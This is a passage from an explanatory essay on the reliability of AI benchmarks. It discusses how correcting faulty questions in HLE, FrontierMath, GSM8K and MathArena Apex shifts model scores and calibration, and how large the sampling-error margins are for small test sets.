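Models scored from 8% to 20% on the revised questions before they were revised, which gives a rough measure of g. The measure is rough because some of these questions probably had minor faults that did not stop a model from answering correctly. The models with the highest overall scores also tended to score highest on these questions, so the faults mostly reinforced the ranking. This helps explain why correcting so many questions changed the ranking so little.

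The faults also made models look overconfident. Zhai and colleagues asked each model how sure it was of its answers and measured the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, known as calibration error. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions, so much of its apparent overconfidence came from the benchmark.

### Corrected answers or easier problems

A score can rise after a correction because models now get credit for right answers, because the revised problems are easier, or because the builder removed problems that models had failed. The HLE results allow a rough check on whether the revised problems are easier.

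The revised questions must make up about 26% of the test, because most models' overall gain is about 26% of their gain on those questions. Before the revision, GPT-5.2 scored 33.35% overall and 14.44% on those questions, so it scored about 40% on the other 74% of the test. After the revision, it scored 52.5% on the revised questions, so they were easier for it than the rest. The difference was larger for Grok, which scored about 24% on the unrevised questions and 43% on the revised ones.

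If the revised questions had been as hard as the others, GPT-5.2's overall gain would have been about 6.7 points instead of 9.9, and Grok's about 4 instead of 9. Gemini's gain would have been almost the same, because the model did about equally well on both groups.

This doesn't mean that the revisions made the questions too easy. A fairly ordinary question could pass HLE's failure screen because its reference answer was wrong, and once repaired it would be easier than the sound questions, which had to be hard to pass. The unrevised group also includes questions that the reviewers could not settle, and any faulty ones among them would lower the group's scores. But a revision can also make a question easier, for example by adding a missing condition that hints at the method.

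The dataset records whether each revision changed the question, the reference answer or the written solution. Other researchers could therefore calculate the gain on questions where only the reference answer changed. Those questions cannot have become easier, although the new answers could still be wrong.

Epoch AI found that FrontierMath scores rose after it corrected the benchmark, while the ranking of models stayed similar. In Tier 4, corrections could add far more to a score than removals. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in that tier and removed 7, leaving 41 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48, or 37.5%. If none of those 18 was removed, the removals alone would raise its score to 18/41, or 44%. Gaining credit for all 12 corrected problems as well would raise it to 30/41, or 73%.

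Removals matter more in other benchmarks, such as GSM8K, where Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 questions and corrected the reference answer to only one. Removing a question is reasonable when it makes no sense, but removals can make a benchmark easier if the faulty questions would have been among the hardest once repaired.

Late in its construction, MathArena's Apex benchmark had 24 problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that further checking removed 12 of them because of flaws that made them unsolvable for the best models. If those 12 had stayed, the model that later scored 80% would have scored about 40%.

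### Sampling error

A score also depends on which problems happen to be in the benchmark and on chance variation between attempts. The usual 95% margin for an observed accuracy p based on n independent answers is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 90% on a 30-problem competition has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Counting MathArena's four runs as 120 independent answers reduces the margin to about 5 points.

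The 5-point margin applies to claims about how well the model does on those 30 problems. MathArena tested this kind of margin by simulating 1,000 new evaluations for each model and benchmark, with the problems held fixed. The intervals contained the model's true average on those problems about 96% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

A 5-point margin is too narrow for a claim about competition problems of the same kind. Suppose a model always solves the same 27 of 30 problems and always fails the other three. Every rerun will give 90%, but next year's competition could contain one problem of the kind it fails, or six. Four identical attempts at a problem give no more information about other problems than one attempt does, so the right margin is 11 points. If the model instead had a 90% chance of solving each problem, the four attempts would be independent and 5 points would be right.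 Most models fall between these two cases.

When two models attempt the same problems, only the problems that exactly one of them solves help to show which is better. Suppose one model solves 27 of 30 problems and another solves 24, all of them among those 27. The lead of 10 percentage points rests on three problems. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these problems, and the same model would solve all three one time in four. The lead shows which model did better on this test, but it is weak evidence about which will do better on the next. Similarly, *Beyond Benchmarks* uses its proof competitions, which have 6 to 12 problems each, to follow the progress of the field, not to compare individual models.

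Adding problems to a benchmark reduces sampling error but not the effect of faulty problems. In the example at the start of this section, the score is 9.3 points too low however large the benchmark is. With 30 problems, the margin of error is about 12.5 points, so the interval around 85.7% still includes 95%, the model's accuracy on sound problems. With 3,000 problems and the same share of faults, the margin is 1.3 points, and the interval, 84.4% to 87.0%, excludes 95%.
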